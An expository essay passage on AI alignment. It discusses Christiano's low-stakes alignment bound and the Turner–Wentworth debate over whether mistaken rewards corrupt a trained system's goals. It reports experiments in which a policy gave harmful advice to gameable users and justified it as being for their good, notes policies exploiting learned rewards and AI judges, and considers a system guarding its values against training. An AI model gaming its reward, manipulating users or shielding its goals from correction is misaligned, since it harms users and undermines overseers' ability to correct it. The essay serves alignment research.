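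Errors that share a cause tend to occur together, even if their average number stays the same. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong. The expected number of errors is one, and the chance of at least one error is 63 per cent. Now suppose instead that there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a flaw in the system's goals makes every decision wrong, and no chance of error otherwise. The expected number of errors is still one, but the chance of any error is only 0.01 per cent. If a single error is enough to cause a catastrophe, the shared cause is much safer. If each error does a small, separate amount of harm, the two cases are equally bad on average.

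That comparison assumes the flaw is improbable. Raters who consistently misjudge some kind of case may make a flaw in the goals likely, and then reflection offers little protection. Williams and colleagues provide some evidence for this worry. They let a policy trained with 10 per cent gameable users reason in writing before it answered. The reasoning almost never led it to avoid the harmful behaviour, and usually justified the advice as being for the user's own good. This was a small model without training in this kind of reasoning, so a more capable one might do better, though it might also produce more convincing justifications for harmful advice.

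### Low stakes and high stakes

How serious a rare error is depends partly on whether there is time to correct it. In *low stakes alignment*, Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. Only average behaviour then matters, over a period much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain the system. For a situation to be low-stakes, AI systems must, among other things, be unable to quickly corrupt their own training or take control of resources.

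In such a setting, developers don't have to anticipate every unusual situation. When the inputs change, the system may do badly for a while, but it adapts once they retrain it on the decisions it actually faced. The total harm is small because no decision made in the meantime could do much damage.

Christiano states the goal as a limit on how far the system's total value falls short of what an aligned one would have achieved. The shortfall should grow no faster than

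ρ × k × √T

where ρ is the most that a single decision can change the outcome, k is the delay before the system can learn from a decision, counted in decisions, and T is the total number of decisions. If T rises from 10,000 to 1,000,000, the allowed shortfall grows only tenfold, so the average shortfall per decision falls to a tenth of what it was. When one decision could destroy everything of value, ρ is as large as the total value at stake and the limit guarantees nothing.

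Theorists can prove a bound of this form for gradient descent only when the loss is convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped, so that every downhill path leads to the lowest point. A neural network's loss is not convex, but Christiano expects something similar to hold anyway and says the experiments he knows of are broadly consistent with that.

His argument also assumes that the developers have a good objective, and in the formal version he supposes that they can compute the exact value of each output. When stakes are low, the model can therefore be wrong for a time without serious harm, but the losses from a signal that stays wrong can keep adding up. As with the reward that was nearly right everywhere, an error of up to e in the signal can cause a loss of up to 2e per decision, or 2eT in total. That loss grows in proportion to T, so over a long enough period it can exceed any limit that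 grows with √T.

The experiments on gameable users fit this description. No single conversation threatened the training process, and the developers could have retrained the model as often as they liked. But more training on the same ratings would have reinforced the harmful advice, because the ratings caused it.

Christiano thinks AI systems could do enormous damage even when stakes are low. In the world he imagines, there are so many safeguards that any large change takes thousands of small steps, but people might not understand the individual steps. He splits alignment roughly into this low-stakes problem and a second one, handling catastrophes, which he says he doesn't yet know how to state precisely.

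One commenter on his post has since concluded that existing techniques are good enough to consider the low-stakes problem solved. That seems premature because policies still learn to exploit learned rewards and AI judges. In a low-stakes setting, though, developers would have the chance to notice the exploitation and change the signal.

### Mistaken rewards in the diamond proposal

Alex Turner and John Wentworth have debated at length how much harm a few mistaken rewards do to a system's goals. In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, Turner describes how developers might train an AI system whose goal is to make diamonds. He chose diamonds to avoid the complexity of human values, and his scenario allows the system to kill everyone as long as it makes many diamonds.

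The system starts with a large pretrained model that already has a concept of a diamond. Its trainers reward it for approaching diamonds and penalise it for approaching other things, such as sapphires, chairs and shiny white objects. Turner expects this to create a "diamond shard", a learned influence on decisions that activates when the system thinks about diamonds. Later, when the system understands its own training, it protects this motivation because losing it would mean fewer diamonds.

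Turner thinks this plan can survive some mistakes. If a trainer accidentally rewards the system near a wall, training might slightly strengthen a habit of turning around at walls. In a footnote, he suggests that the strength of the desired value varies smoothly with the number of mistaken rewards. He makes an exception for very weak shards, which might never connect to the system's planning or might not form at all.

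Wentworth called the reliance on correct labels a fatal flaw. When the trainers make mistakes, a system that has learned how they assign rewards predicts the rewards better than one that has learned what a diamond is, so training should strengthen the first system.

Quintin Pope doubted that a network would learn such a remote cause. He argued that people don't discover their brains' reward circuitry by observing what they enjoy, and that networks often memorise exceptions instead of learning a rule that explains them. Wentworth answered that the system only has to pick up simple patterns in the mistakes, not model the whole process, and that human mistakes usually have such patterns.

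Turner asked for a concrete case. If trainers rewarded 99 per cent of approaches to cut gems but only 90 per cent of approaches to uncut ones, he expected at worst a mild preference for cut gems. Wentworth agreed that failing to reward something the trainers want is rarely dangerous. The danger comes from rewarding something they don't want, such as approaching a convincing fake diamond. Training then strengthens an attraction to things that look like diamonds, which prevails when it conflicts with the attraction to real ones.

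A numerical example shows why the two sides expected such different amounts of harm. Suppose the trainers give 990 rewards for approaching real diamonds and 10 for approaching fakes they mistake for real ones. An attraction to real diamonds accounts for 990 of these rewards, while an attraction to anything that looks like a diamond accounts for all 1,000.

- If an attraction's strength is proportional to the rewards it accounts for, the attraction to lookalikes ends up about 1 per cent stronger. The system wants both.
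- If each reward that an attraction accounts for doubles its strength, the attraction to lookalikes ends up 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as strong. Ten mistakes in a thousand have decided what the system wants.

Wentworth expected something like the second rule, in which a shard's weight grows exponentially with the number of rewards it correctly predicts. Turner replied that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour the system was using when it received a reward, rather than scoring predictions. He also thought that exponential growth would probably make his own account fail even if the trainers made no mistakes. Wentworth later said that his objection didn't depend on the exact rate of growth, because long training on varied data, or a tendency for one shard to win every conflict, could have the same result.

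Trainers can also penalise the fakes they notice. Suppose they catch 40 crude fakes but still miss the 10 convincing ones. Under the doubling rule, the 40 penalties count against a general attraction to lookalikes, so the attraction to real diamonds ends up much stronger. But Wentworth pointed out that the system might well have a concept that covers both real diamonds and fakes good enough to fool most people, since people use both in the same kind of jewellery. An attraction to that category fits all 1,000 rewards and all 40 penalties, and is again 1,024 times as strong as an attraction to real diamonds alone. Only correct feedback on the convincing fakes changes this ratio, however many crude ones the trainers catch.

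Turner still did not find the fake diamonds dangerous. He argued that most of the system's rewards would come from tasks where the difference between real and convincing fake diamonds hardly comes up, such as collecting diamonds in video games. Once the diamond shard reliably earned those rewards, training would do little to strengthen a more complicated alternative. The system might end up valuing fakes as well, but it would still make plenty of diamonds. He added that he would think more about whether Wentworth's argument had a stronger version.

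Turner and Wentworth also disagreed about what a mixture of motivations would do. Turner compared it to a negotiation, in which more interests make it more likely that at least one is the intended one and gets a share of the outcome. Wentworth objected that if every motivation is a slightly wrong version of what the trainers wanted, some action probably exploits the flaws in all of them at once.

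Another participant suggested that the outcome might depend on what the system learned first. If it valued diamonds before it understood its trainers' mistakes, it could choose not to exploit those mistakes, to keep its values from changing. Wentworth considered this an advanced skill, which a system would acquire long after it had learned the patterns in the mistakes. Others thought it might take no special skill, because the system would only have to keep pursuing diamonds.

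By the end, Turner conceded that trainers may need to give reliable rewards in the situations that come up in training. But he maintained that they don't need a reward that would be right in every situation the system could imagine, a goal he considers hopeless. He argued that the system uses its values to choose plans and does not aim to find plans that those values would wrongly favor.

No experiment has tested the diamond proposal, but earlier results bear on parts of the exchange. In the calculation for a verifier with a blind spot, wrong answers in the blind spot gained exponentially on right ones, as Wentworth would expect. But this happened only because the policy sometimes wrote them, as Turner would insist. In the experiments on gameable users, the policy learned a harmful habit but kept the good one, which looks more like Pope's and Turner's mixture of motivations than like one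 motivation replacing the other. With the gameable users, however, the harmful habit prevailed.
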